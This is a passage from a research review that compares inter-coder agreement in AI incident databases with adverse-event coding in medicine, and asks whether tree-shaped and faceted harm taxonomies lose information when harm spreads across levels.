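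Even a high average would be hard to interpret. The annotators all belonged to the working group, which compared their answers and revised the definitions as it went along. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy. Calculating alpha for a single incident is also unusual. If each annotator named one harm, any disagreement would make alpha exactly zero, because the observed and expected disagreement would be calculated from the same codes. The tool presumably treated each possible harm as a separate question, so with 69 specific harms, most of the agreement would be on harms that nobody chose.

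Hoffmann and Frase describe where annotators using CSET's scheme disagreed but give no agreement coefficient. Annotators were most consistent about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, so viewers missed much of the match. Some people might call this a disappointment, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

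This experience influenced the design of CSETv1. Hoffmann and Frase chose its three kinds of intangible harm partly because coders can judge them with reasonable certainty. Under their codebook, coders should record discrimination only if there is clear evidence of it, not because they expect it. Rules like these probably improve agreement, but they leave some real harms unrecorded.

According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, two annotators independently classified every incident in the scheme. The database presents individual annotators' codes as separate taxonomies, including *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, so other researchers could calculate an agreement coefficient. Neither taxonomy's page gives an agreement figure, and nobody seems to have published one based on these codes.

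Such a calculation would be especially informative because CSET's annotators answer a separate question about each of the framework's four elements of AI harm before they assess the overall level of harm. A researcher could see at which step two annotators disagreed. The result might overstate agreement, however, because CSET's peer review before publication may have removed some disagreements.

Kumar and colleagues give no agreement coefficient for the Agent Incident Registry because their second reviewer, who checked all 487 records, could see the existing labels. Instead, they flagged 113 records in which it was debatable whether the agent, a person or something else had acted. Among the records they attributed to the agent, 33% involved real harm. Without the debatable records, the share is 32%. Reassigning all the debatable records could lower the share to 27% at most or raise it to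 42%. This range is arguably more useful than a kappa, since it shows the largest effect the debatable labels could have on this one finding.

### Smaller and narrower tests

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) introduced a taxonomy with open-ended tags for AI security incidents. Three of its authors tagged five incidents, and the average Jaccard similarity between their tags was 0.71 (range 0.65 to 0.78). They disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. Agreement between ChatGPT and the human coders was lower, at around 0.55.

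*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of incidents involving children, reports an alpha of 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes, and a kappa of 0.58 for flags that mark a plausible worst case.

Two studies of technical failures found higher agreement. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 failures in services that run AI models into four root causes. Labelling 31 of them a second time gave a kappa of 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.00. Before the main coding, two raters tested the rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents and revised it.

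In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an engineer at Meta separately sorted 20 incidents into classes of failure and agreed on all of them, for a kappa of 1.00. The engineer had only the definitions and the incident descriptions. With so few incidents, this result is still compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 14%. Two of the incidents involved legal advice or citations that a model had made up, so they fitted both the hallucination class and the legal liability class, and both coders chose liability. A taxonomy that mixes mechanisms, such as hallucination, with consequences, such as liability, will produce more cases like these, and other coders may not resolve them the same way.

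The table includes the groups that tested their coding but published no coefficient.

| Study | Coders and sample | What they coded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT pilot | Two experts, 10 incidents | Severity | Weighted kappa 0.31 |
| | | EU risk level | Weighted kappa 0.56 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues (DISC) | Two language models, about 900 incidents | Risk type | Kappa 0.88–0.90 |
| | | Harmed party | Kappa 0.76–0.83 |
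| | | Impact layer | Kappa 0.73–0.80 |
| | | Provider | Kappa 0.86–0.92 |
| | | Deployer | Kappa 0.66–0.84 |
| | One person and one model, 100 incidents | All labels | Kappa 0.92 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Two people, 150 incidents | Harm category | Alpha 0.73 |
| | | Failure mode | Alpha 0.67 |
| | | Worst-case flags | Kappa 0.58 |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | Three people, 5 incidents | Open-ended tags | Mean Jaccard similarity 0.71 |
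| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Engineers, 31 incidents | Root cause | Kappa 0.89 |
| *Evaluation Blindness* | Two people, 20 incidents | Class of failure | Kappa 1.00 |
| Abercrombie and colleagues (AIAAIC) | Working group, 39 incidents | Specific harms | Alpha calculated, average not published |
| Hoffmann and Frase (CSET) | Two annotators per incident | Harm and other fields | None published |
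| Kumar and colleagues | Reviewer who saw the labels, 487 incidents | All fields | None, on purpose |

### What explains the differences

The studies in the table differ too much to show whether trees or facets work better. Comparisons within one study are more informative, since the same coders read the same material.

These comparisons suggest that agreement depends heavily on the question. Jiao and colleagues' coders agreed better on the kind of harm than on how the system failed, and DISC's models agreed better on risk type than on the harmed party. *DisaBench* (2026), which tests language models for harm to disabled people, also reports lower agreement on severity, although its annotators rated prompts rather than incidents. Alpha was 0.86 for the type of disability, 0.63 for whether the prompt was harmful, and between 0.43 and 0.56 for aspects of severity.

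The annotators in *DisaBench* could read the whole prompt, so missing facts can't explain why they disagreed about severity. They ranked the categories of harm by severity in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99, but differed on how high to score them. An example of each severity level might therefore help incident coders more than longer reports would.

How a team settles disagreements can change how much harm it reports. In another part of *DisaBench*, two annotators judged whether models' answers were harmful. They agreed on 382 answers, of which 17.5% were harmful, and disagreed on 143. After a fifth rater decided the disputed ones, the harmful share of all the answers was 23.6%. An incident database that kept only undisputed codes could undercount harms in the same way.

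Thin reports probably lower agreement on causes. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, engineers reached a kappa of 0.89 when classifying failures in production systems, which normally have technical records. Jiao and colleagues' coders reached an alpha of 0.67 when inferring failure modes from public reports. But the engineers also had only four categories and a rulebook that had already been trialled, which could explain some of the difference. Paeth and colleagues expect harms to society to be the hardest to analyse and compare, because the effect may be invisible in any one person's case. The published coefficients don't separate incidents involving such harms from the rest, so it isn't known how much worse agreement on them is.

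Most of these tests also gave the coders the same reports to read. Agreement would probably be lower between two databases that collect different articles about the same event.

Models may agree partly because they are alike. All three models in the DISC study are versions of Claude, probably trained on much of the same material. Krippendorff's warning about coders who know each other well seems to apply here, because similar models may make the same mistakes. Opus 5.5 also agreed closely with a person, which is some evidence against this explanation. Models from the same company can also differ a great deal. In MIT's pilot, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than chance on the EU risk level, while Opus 4.6 did not. A stronger test would compare models from different companies with several people, one facet at a time.

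None of the studies isolates the effect of taxonomy design on agreement. MIT's pilot comes closest, because the same two reviewers used a two-level tree, flat causal facets and severity scales on the same 10 incidents. But the tree and the facets recorded different things, so a difference in agreement could come from the subject matter or the number of categories. DISC has the same limitation, since its tree categories record the type of risk and its other facets record who was involved and where the harm arose.

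Some incidents in the AIID have both CSET and MIT codes, although, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, none of its taxonomies covers the whole database. A researcher could use these incidents to check whether the two schemes give the same answer on discrimination. But people coded one scheme and a language model the other, so a direct comparison would still require the same coders to apply both.

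## Design and agreement in medical adverse-event coding

No study of AI incidents isolates the effect of taxonomy design on agreement between coders, but there is more evidence from medicine. For decades, hospitals, drug companies and regulators have coded adverse events, which are harmful or unwanted events in patients during treatment, whether or not the treatment caused them. Their coding vocabularies use single-parent lists, polyhierarchies and post-coordination. For several of these vocabularies, researchers have measured how well coders agree with one another.

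### One overdose in three vocabularies

Southern, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *The three-part model for coding causes and mechanisms of healthcare-related adverse events*, take an example from the World Health Organization's guide to ICD-11, the latest version of its International Classification of Diseases. A patient goes into hospital to have their diabetes stabilised. A doctor mistakenly prescribes three times the usual dose of an antidiabetic drug, the staff give it, and the patient's blood sugar falls too low (hypoglycaemia).

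Drug companies would code this event with the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). Industry and regulators developed it in the 1990s, and companies must use it when they apply for drug approval in the European Union or Japan. Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche describe its five levels in *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (2012). The Lowest Level Terms are mostly synonyms and alternative spellings that a doctor might write down. Each belongs to a Preferred Term, which stands for a single medical concept. Preferred Terms are gathered into two levels of groups, and the top level consists of System Organ Classes, such as "Hepatobiliary disorders".

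For the overdose, a coder would look for a Lowest Level Term close to the doctor's words, and that term would lead to the Preferred Term "Hypoglycaemia" in the class for metabolism and nutrition. The dosing error needs a second term from the class for injuries and poisoning. Neither term shows that the error caused the low blood sugar. The drug's name goes in a separate field.

A Preferred Term can belong to several System Organ Classes, but only one is its primary class. Standard summary tables use the primary class, so each event is counted once, and people can also find the event through its other classes. Cimino proposed much the same compromise, with several hierarchies and one of them reserved for counting.

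Even so, related events can end up in different classes. Schroll and colleagues point out that "Hepatic function abnormal" is in the class for liver disorders, while "liver function test abnormal" is in the class for investigations. A summary table would show what may be the same problem in two places. The same can happen with low blood sugar, since a coder may record either the condition or the blood test that revealed it. Standardised MedDRA Queries address this with ready-made lists of terms related to one medical problem, whichever branches they come from, so a query for liver problems can collect both liver terms.

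SNOMED CT, the clinical vocabulary that many hospitals use for patient records, lets a coder write the overdose as one expression. The expression links the concept for hypoglycaemia to the concept for an overdose of an antidiabetic drug through the relationship "due to". SNOMED International, which maintains the vocabulary, gives a simpler example in its guide, where a coder narrows the causative agent of "bacterial pneumonia" from bacteria to one species, *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. The relationships follow formal logic, so software can often recognise that two differently built expressions mean the same thing, which partly solves Cimino's problem of duplicate descriptions.

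ICD-11 separates its polyhierarchy from its statistical list. Tegegne and colleagues describe the polyhierarchy, called the Foundation, as a network of detailed entities that can each have several parents. The WHO selects entities from the Foundation to make the statistical list, which has about 17,000 codes, each with a single parent. "Other specified" and "Unspecified" exist only in this list, because it must have a place for every case.

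Coders also combine these ICD-11 codes, describing harm from healthcare as a cluster of three parts: the harm to the patient, the cause (such as a drug, procedure or device) and the mode, which is how the cause produced the harm. The overdose becomes 5A21/PL00&XM8S35/PL13.0. The first code is hypoglycaemia in a patient with diabetes, PL00 is harm from a drug, XM8S35 adds that it was an antidiabetic drug, and PL13.0 is overdose. ICD-10, the previous version, had no systematic way to link several codes to the same adverse event.

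| Vocabulary | Hierarchy | Record of the overdose | Link between error and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedDRA | Several parents, one primary path for counting | Two separate terms | None in the codes |
| SNOMED CT | Several parents | One expression built from several concepts | The relationship "due to" |
| ICD-11 | Several parents in the Foundation, one in the statistical list | One cluster of harm, cause and mode | The cluster itself |

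### Agreement with MedDRA

Schroll and colleagues searched three medical databases and found only one study that compared two people coding the same events from clinical trials. In that study, Toneatti and colleagues gave 260 descriptions of adverse events to two experienced coders who had not used MedDRA before. The coders chose different Preferred Terms for 32 of them (12%). At a higher level of the hierarchy, they disagreed on only about 5%, so more than half of the disagreements were between related terms.

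The study reports no chance-corrected coefficient, but this omission matters less here than it did for MIT's causal facets. With thousands of terms to choose from, two people would rarely pick the same one by chance, so 88% agreement would probably give a kappa just below 0.88.

Agreement did not guarantee accuracy. A medical committee found that 8% of the codes were wrong among events the coders had considered easy. When the researchers extended the work to 1,640 events, about 10% of the codes were wrong. Schroll and colleagues were surprised that nobody had followed up the study, and called for larger ones.

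Some of MedDRA's coding rules may raise agreement but reduce validity. According to a 2011 guide for coders, the correct code for a patient who "cut her own wrist" is a self-inflicted laceration, unless the record clearly gives suicide as the purpose. Two coders who follow the rule will agree, but suicide attempts become harder to find in the data. CSET's rule that coders should record discrimination only when the evidence is clear involves the same trade-off.

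### When the terms are too fine

MedDRA has far more terms than the vocabularies it replaced. Schroll and colleagues describe a comparison in which 315 terms from an older WHO vocabulary corresponded to 943 Preferred Terms in MedDRA. MedDRA had more than 18,000 Preferred Terms in 2012, and a later review, *Placebo-Related Adverse Events in Rheumatoid Arthritis*, gives the figure as 24,289.

Fine-grained terms match doctors' words more closely than broad ones. In a trial coded with both MedDRA and an older American dictionary, 90% of the MedDRA terms were exact or acceptable matches, compared with 62% of the older dictionary's terms. But fine-grained terms divide cases into smaller groups, which Schroll and colleagues call signal dilution. Insomnia, for example, could be coded under 11 Preferred Terms.

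Suppose 44 of 500 patients who take a new drug have trouble sleeping, compared with 22 of 500 who take a placebo. A difference that large would arise by chance in fewer than one trial in 100. If the coders spread these cases evenly over the 11 terms, each term has four cases in the drug group and two in the placebo group, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The side effect would then be hidden in the table even if every coder chose a defensible term.

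A trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents initially concluded that the drug was "generally well tolerated", though the paroxetine group had more cases of "emotional lability". The US drug regulator and independent experts found that the trial had used this term only for patients with suicidal tendencies. It had coded other suicidal patients under "aggression" or "exacerbation of depression". Schroll and colleagues think the miscoding was deliberate, but careless coding could have the same effect.

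Broad categories hide harms too. A count of gastrointestinal events combines nausea with bleeding ulcers. If most patients in a two-year trial have a headache at some point, the total for neurological events will be high in both groups, and a rarer neurological illness will barely change it.

Queries can restore the lost cases by grouping related terms, and analysts can choose a different group for each question. However, people may not use them much. In a 2006 survey by MedDRA's maintainers, most respondents relied on the primary paths and made limited use of the secondary ones, although only 12 of the 29 people invited replied. Analysts who choose queries after seeing the results can also introduce bias by picking the grouping that makes a drug look safest.

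Having one primary path per term also causes disputes. In an HIV trial, researchers chose the System Organ Class that best suited the trial's objectives for each event, and 23% of their choices differed from MedDRA's primary class. Using the official path makes trials comparable, but it may not suit a particular trial's research question.

AI incident databases are small, so dilution could affect them sooner. If the 69 specific harms in AIAAIC's tree were equally common, a database of 750 incidents with one harm each would have about 11 incidents per category. In practice, a few categories would hold most incidents, and many others would hold only one or two.

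### Agreement with SNOMED CT

Post-coordination lets a coder describe an event precisely, but it also gives coders more ways to describe the same event. Andrews, Richesson and Krischer (2007), in *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts*, sent 319 questions and answers from rare-disease research forms to three professional medical coding companies. The companies could use any SNOMED CT concepts, including post-coordinated ones. They showed no significant agreement, even under a very liberal definition of agreement.

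The companies coded questions from research forms, not adverse events, and the core concept of a question may be harder to identify than an illness. The study also can't show how much of the disagreement came from post-coordination, because the companies did not code the same items without it.

A more recent study, *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues, 2025), left post-coordination out of its analysis and found much better agreement. Two rheumatologists coded lines from the diagnosis lists in hospital letters and chose exactly the same codes for 73% of the lines compared. The figure was 82% for lines with a single finding but only 8% for lines with several, such as "Anxiety and depression". Few lines had several findings, and the percentages are consistent with about 12 such lines and one match.

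The drop from 82% to 8% is larger than one would expect just because coders had more chances to disagree. If they agree on each finding 82% of the time, they should agree on both findings in about two-thirds of lines that have two. Coders also have to decide how many findings a line contains and which details are part of another finding. This matters for AI incidents like the Dutch case, which has many, partly overlapping harms.

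Del-Pinto and colleagues also tested an assumption behind partial credit in hierarchies, that codes close together in the hierarchy are similar in meaning. A panel of clinicians rated each set of codes as good, acceptable or not acceptable, and the researchers counted the steps between each set and the correct codes. Sets closer to the correct codes usually got better ratings. However, when one coder recorded "Mild colitis" as "Disorder of colon", which is one step away, the panel rejected it as too broad, and nearly a third of the acceptable sets were more than three steps away. Partial credit based on distance is therefore a reasonable approximation for a large sample but unreliable for a single record.

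Missing definitions may explain some of the disagreement between coders using SNOMED CT. *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* notes that few of its concepts have a written definition, although logical relationships describe many of them. Schroll and colleagues make the same complaint about MedDRA. A coder choosing between two similar terms has little more than their names and positions in the hierarchy to go by. AI incident schemes are small enough to define every category, and most do.

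### Agreement with ICD-11

*Field testing a new ICD coding system* (Eastwood, Southern et al., 2022) reports the largest ICD-11 field test with published agreement figures. Six professional coders had 20 hours of classes and 40 hours of practice at home, then used a 2018 draft of ICD-11 to recode 2,896 hospital records from Calgary. To test agreement, two coders independently coded the same 60 records. After 40 records, kappa was 0.50 for the patient's main condition. The coders then discussed their differences, had more training and consulted experts, and after 60 records kappa had reached 0.88.

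The high figure covers only the main condition, and the researchers compared only the broad parent codes, so "heart attack" and a specific type of heart attack counted as a match. The researchers also measured agreement after the coders had discussed their disagreements, so the coders were no longer fully independent. The test still shows that coders can learn a large vocabulary. Average coding time fell from 23.6 minutes per record to 9.9, although the later hospitals also had less complex cases.

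Coding harm was much harder. Nurses separately read the same hospitals' records and noted any harm from healthcare. In an early analysis of 1,009 records from the first hospital, the coders recorded harm in 88. They recorded it in 31.3% of the records where the nurses had found it, and recorded no harm in 94.6% of the rest. These figures imply that the nurses found harm in about 128 records, and that the coders also found it in about 40 of those. The two groups would then have agreed on about 87% of the records, for a kappa of only about 0.30.

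The nurses relied on clinical knowledge and the coders on coding rules, and Eastwood and colleagues had not given either group a definition of each harm, so the gap does not show that the coders were wrong about the harms they missed. But a database built from the coders' work would have missed about two-thirds of the cases that the nurses found, however well it classified the others. AI incident databases probably have a similar problem, since coders can overlook harms that reports mention only in passing.

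Agreement was better when the researchers selected the harms in advance. In *Documentation of Drug-Related Problems with ICD-11* (2022), Andrikyan, Jung-Poppe and colleagues gave two pharmacists 100 cases from a German hospital, half of them adverse drug reactions and half medication errors that had not harmed anyone. The pharmacists initially agreed on 88% of the cases, the same percentage as the MedDRA coders, although the material and codes were quite different. A third reviewer settled the rest.

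Some disagreements came from categories that overlap within a facet. For example, doctors should not prescribe more than 20 mg of simvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, to a patient taking amlodipine for blood pressure. If the patient gets 40 mg, a coder could correctly record the mode as an overdose, a drug interaction or a prescription that the patient's other treatment rules out. Putting the mode in its own facet does not help the coder choose between these, so a codebook would need a tie-breaking rule like those in DISC.

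ICD-11's coding tool has "sanctioning rules", which list the codes that may be combined and are meant to prevent absurd combinations. In the study, these rules also blocked valid ones. Using the default order of codes, the pharmacists could fully describe only 15 of the 50 drug reactions. The rules prevented them from recording that an overdose of the blood thinner warfarin had caused a bleed in the gut, and they could not link any of the 50 harmless errors to a drug.

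When Andrikyan and colleagues put the codes in a different order, the tool accepted all 50 reactions. The official guide neither recommended nor forbade this order. If some hospitals used it and others kept the default, the data would again contain duplicate descriptions. A faceted AI scheme could face the same choice, because a rule against nonsensical combinations such as psychological harm to the environment is easy to write, but a long list of such rules may exclude events that nobody anticipated.

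### Severity, causality and avoidability

Medical coders record what happened and often also judge how severe an event was, whether the treatment caused it and whether it was preventable. Severity scales have quite different designs. The Harm Scale of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) runs from no harm to death. The index of the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP) has nine categories, A to I. Category A is a situation that could cause an error, B is an error that did not reach the patient, and C to I range from an error that reached the patient without harm to one that contributed to death.

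The NCC MERP index therefore records in a single code whether an error happened, how far it got and how much harm it did, a mixture much like the one in the OECD's severity field. The overdose example would be coded E if the harm was temporary and needed treatment, or F if the patient had to stay in hospital longer. Treatment and length of stay are easier to check in a record than whether harm was "moderate".

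Klopotowska, Wierenga and colleagues (2013), in *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, tested several of these judgements on the same cases. A doctor and a pharmacist reviewed the records of older patients in Dutch hospitals. A year later they reviewed 25 of the patients again, and a second doctor and pharmacist, whom the researchers had trained in the method, reviewed almost the same 25.

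| Question | Same pair, a year later (kappa) | Different pairs (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Did a drug-related event occur? | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| How likely is it that the drug caused it? | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Was it preventable? | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Was it serious? | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The pairs agreed far better on severity than on causality. Klopotowska and colleagues credit the US National Cancer Institute's severity scale, which defines five grades separately for each type of event. The grades for low blood sugar, for example, depend on the measured glucose level. The comparison somewhat favors severity, because the researchers reduced the five grades to two, mild or moderate versus serious. Agreement on causality may also be low because the team had already dropped events with an unlikely link to a drug and rated most of the remaining ones "nearly certain". With 25 patients, the estimates are rough,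 but the 95% confidence intervals for causality (−0.11 to 0.49) and severity (0.66 to 1.0) do not overlap.

The two pairs found 37 and 36 events, but only 29 were the same. The doctor and pharmacist in the first pair also differed from each other. Of the 118 events they identified across all 250 patients, both found 58, the doctor alone found 32, and the pharmacist alone found 28.

Other studies also report poor agreement on whether an event was avoidable. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, different doctors read 19 records in two rounds. Kappa was 0.66 for whether an adverse event had occurred and 0.03 for whether it was preventable. The preventability figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval that reaches 0.55, but it suggests that knowing the outcome does not make clear what somebody should have done differently.

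Bracken, Nunn and colleagues (2017), in *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, tried to make judgements of avoidability more objective with a flow diagram. Reviewers answer yes-or-no questions about whether a suitable guideline or treatment plan exists and whether staff followed it, rather than relying on a general sense of good practice. Their answers lead to a rating of "unassessable", "not avoidable", "possibly avoidable" or "definitely avoidable".

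Six reviewers (two nurses, two pharmacists and two doctors) used the tool on 50 drug reactions in children. The global kappa, which measures agreement across all six, was 0.31, and pairwise kappas ranged from 0.12 to 0.75. An existing scale had pairwise kappas of 0.21 to 0.36 in an earlier test, but that test used different cases and only three reviewers, so it isn't clear that the new tool is better.

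The flow diagram shifted some of the judgement to finding the relevant guidelines, which reviewers had to do themselves. Some relied on memory, not always correctly. They agreed best on cancer cases, with an average exact agreement of 80%, compared with 59% for heart cases. Bracken and colleagues suggest that the many detailed protocols for cancer treatment could explain this. Reviewers who worked in groups of three did no better than individuals, matching a senior panel's verdict in 47% of cases on average, compared with 54% for individuals.

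Causality can be easier to judge in general than for a particular patient. Lishman, Cragg and colleagues (2025), in *ICD-10 Codes to Identify Adverse Drug Events Associated with Antibiotics*, asked a doctor and a pharmacist whether each of 695 diagnosis codes was likely, possibly or unlikely to describe harm from antibiotics. The two reviewers chose the same category for 86% of the codes. Kappa was 0.54, or 0.60 when larger disagreements counted more. Most of the codes were plainly unlikely to describe such harm, so the reviewers would often have agreed by chance.

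### Does the question matter more than the design?

In *Representation of ophthalmology concepts by electronic systems* (2006), three doctors coded the same 242 concepts from eye cases with each of five vocabularies, and an independent eye doctor judged whether their codes meant the same thing. All three agreed on 44% of the concepts with SNOMED CT but on only 12% with LOINC, a vocabulary mainly for tests and measurements. Much of the gap came from differences in coverage. Among concepts that a vocabulary covered adequately, agreement ranged from 33% with LOINC to 64% with ICD-9-CM, an American version of an older ICD, and none of the differences between vocabularies was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the vocabularies are equally good, since a gap between 33% and 64% would matter in practice if it were real.

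*Quantitative analysis of manual annotation of clinical text samples* (Miñarro-Giménez, Cornet and colleagues, 2019) compared SNOMED CT with a large mixture of other vocabularies, using medical texts translated into six languages. For English, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37 with SNOMED CT and 0.36 with the mixture. Alpha was 0.64 with both when only the annotators' codes had to match, not their ratings of how well the codes fitted.

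Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues conclude that agreement is low whichever vocabulary annotators use, but their Swedish results are less clear. Alpha was 0.30 with SNOMED CT and 0.49 with the mixture, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. However, the Swedish version of SNOMED CT had only one term for each concept, so it offered few synonyms to search for, and the Swedish mixture covered much less of the text. Annotators may therefore have agreed more with the mixture because they had fewer codes to choose from, rather than because of the structure of the hierarchy.

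The table sets these results beside comparisons in which something other than the vocabulary changed.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Two English annotators, 20 texts | Alpha 0.37 and 0.36 |
| Vocabulary | Two Swedish annotators, 20 texts | Alpha 0.30 and 0.49 |
| Level of detail | Two MedDRA coders, 260 events | 88% for Preferred Terms, about 95% higher up |
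| Findings per line | Two rheumatologists, diagnosis lists | 82% for one finding, 8% for several |
| Question | Two pairs of experts, 25 patients | Kappa 0.85 for severity, 0.19 for causality |
| Pair of reviewers | 50 drug reactions, Liverpool tool | Kappa from 0.12 to 0.75 |

On this evidence, the type of question affects agreement more than the choice of vocabulary does. The comparison does not isolate the effect of structure, because the vocabularies also differ in size, coverage and language, and neither study compared a single-parent tree with a faceted version of the same categories. The level of detail and the number of codes expected for each record are also design choices, and both clearly matter.

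Agreement on the same question, such as severity, can also vary between studies. The Dutch experts nearly always agreed on severity, but the reviewers rating AI incidents in MIT's pilot had a weighted kappa of only 0.31. The Dutch experts had specific criteria for each type of event, patients' full records and only two grades to choose between. Agreement seems to depend largely on whether coders can find the answer in the record and check it against a written rule. Cause and avoidability are harder to judge because coders have to imagine what would have happened otherwise.

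### What carries over to AI incidents

Some of medicine's practices would transfer easily to an AI incident scheme. The scheme could describe each severity level separately for each kind of harm, using details that reports often mention, such as the amount of money lost or whether someone needed hospital treatment. It could keep one primary path for counting and publish ready-made queries that collect related categories from several branches. For example, a query for false content could combine the two branches where MIT's domain tree places it.

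ICD-11's rules on causation are also useful for coding AI incidents. According to *Decision algorithm for when to use the ICD-11 3-part model*, the model is for events with an established causal link to healthcare. If the link is unclear, coders must describe the event another way. An AI scheme could let coders link a cause to a harm only when a source states the connection, and otherwise list the two separately. Wording would still cause trouble because journalists, like doctors, use "after" to suggest a cause. Andrikyan and colleagues point out that doctors often write that a cough began "after" a patient started a drug when they suspect the drug, although under ICD-11's guide "after" does not imply a cause.

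Medical coders are usually better trained than people who code AI incidents. Eastwood's coders were already certified professionals when they began 60 hours of training and practice, while students coded incidents for CSET's first taxonomy. Training explains only part of the difference, because the three companies in the study by Andrews and colleagues were also professionals. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to training is a clearer codebook, like the revised instructions in MIT's pilot.

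Medical vocabularies also change in a more controlled way than the GMF scheme for AI failures, whose coders can add labels as they go. Companies can only propose terms for MedDRA, and its maintainers consider them for updates twice a year. Even so, 38 of the 436 Lowest Level Terms that Toneatti and colleagues checked (9%) had moved to a different Preferred Term or System Organ Class when a new version came out.

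Medical and AI incident coding differ most in their evidence. Medical reviewers can read test results, prescriptions and notes that staff made at the time, and doctors may also learn about causes by stopping a drug or starting it again. Coders of AI incidents mostly have only news reports. Access to a system's logs would probably help but would not be enough, since the Dutch experts had detailed patient data and still agreed poorly on causality.

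Unlike hospitals, AI databases can also have a single model code every incident. Klopotowska and colleagues found that the same pair of Dutch experts was more consistent over a year than two different pairs were with each other, so they advise using the same team to measure changes over time. A database that keeps the same model and instructions could show trends in the same way, provided the reports don't change much. Its counts might not match another database's, and replacing the model could shift the trend even if the incidents stayed the same. Recoding a sample of old incidents with the new model would show how large the shift was.

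## Whether hierarchies lose information when harm spreads

Training and clearer rules help coders agree about a harm, but only if the scheme gives them somewhere to record it. A critic could argue that trees fail on this point, in three steps:

1. Harm from an AI incident often spreads across levels, from a person to an institution and on to society.
2. A single-parent hierarchy gives each incident one place.
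3. The counts therefore include one level of harm per incident and leave out the rest.

The reasoning is valid, but there is less evidence than one might expect about how often harm spreads. The claim about trees is also true only of trees with a single-label rule.

### How often harm spreads

Recent work gives good reasons to expect harm to spread. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) describes how one error, such as a model inventing a fact, can cause legal and operational trouble across a whole organisation. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) traces emotional harm through several levels. A person comes to depend on a chatbot, their relationships with other people change as a side effect, and systems that stir up emotions in millions of people may affect democratic debate. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici et al., 2025) notes that one case can involve several harmed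 parties and several types of harm.

These descriptions show what can happen, but not how often. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) comes closest to a count. It reports that, among incidents from the AI Incident Database, 39% harmed members of the public, 35% harmed users and 34% harmed vulnerable people. The figures add up to 108%, so some incidents harmed more than one group. But all three groups consist of people, and one person can belong to two of them. A child harmed at school, for example, counts as vulnerable because of their age and as a member of the public because they can't avoid going to school. The overlap shows that one incident often needs several labels, but not how often harm passes from people to institutions.

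Harm can also reach society without any cascade. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes an article, *Beyond the Individual*, which argues that AI's societal harm typically comes from a widespread or repeated practice rather than a single occurrence. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) give the example of the chatbot Grok, which at its peak generated about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualised images of people per hour. They judged that a single image might score 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, while the millions of images together would score 4 or 5.

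In a case like that, coders could correctly label every image as harm to an individual, and still no record would show the harm to society. Neither a tree nor a set of facets prevents this, because the missing harm belongs to the whole group of incidents, so someone has to create a record for the group. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act similarly requires financial firms to assess related IT incidents together if they have the same root cause.

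### One place or one label

A tree can allow one label per incident or several, so an incident is not always limited to one place in it. In its pilot study, MIT had reviewers and models choose one category from each taxonomy. It suggests that future coders could instead score the relevance of every category. These scores would keep more information, but a low score might mean either that the harm was minor or that the coder was unsure.

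A faceted scheme can have the same defect. Allmendinger and colleagues' codebook for the DISC data set has separate fields for harm type, harmed party and impact layer. Coders enter every type of harm that the sources show, but only the party "most directly harmed" and the first layer at which harm occurred. The codebook treats later lawsuits, fines and investigations as part of the same incident. If a faulty system ruined a family and then discredited the agency that used it, the record might list several types of harm but would name only the family as harmed.

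This rule affects how to read one of the study's findings. In 41% of the incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, the companies involved did not disclose the relevant type of risk either before the incident or in their next regular filing. The figure was 53% for harm to groups and 78% for harm to society. But an incident that hurt one person first and an election later counts as harm to individuals. The 78% therefore covers only incidents in which society was the most direct victim. Companies may treat wider harm differently when it starts with an identifiable person.

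So the loss that the critic describes comes from the single-label rule, and it can occur in a tree or in a facet.

### What a multi-label tree still loses

If coders using a tree can enter as many labels as they like, they can record every type of harm, but the labels may not show the level at which each harm occurred. In AIAAIC's tree, "Financial and Business" and "Reputational" both cover individuals as well as organisations. A record with both labels could describe a person who lost a job and a good name, or a company that lost customers.

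Losing the level of harm matters less if the type of harm nearly always implies who suffered it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that political and economic harms affected society in all but one case, so for those harms the type is a good substitute for the level. Autonomy harms, the most common type in that study, fell on individuals or organisations other than the system's user in all but one case, so the type doesn't show which of those two levels was affected.

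A hierarchy also loses totals for related harms that sit under different parents. Abercrombie and colleagues, for example, put harm to personal health and harm to public health under different parents. Suppose 30 incidents are labeled personal health and 12 public health, with 8 labeled both. Then 34 incidents harmed someone's health, but no total in the tree gives that figure. Adding the two label counts gives 42, because it counts the 8 twice.

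This loss is milder than the one the critic describes, because the labels are still in the records and a query can find all 34 incidents. A second parent category would also help, since damage to public health is always a harm to both health and society.

### A hundred invented incidents

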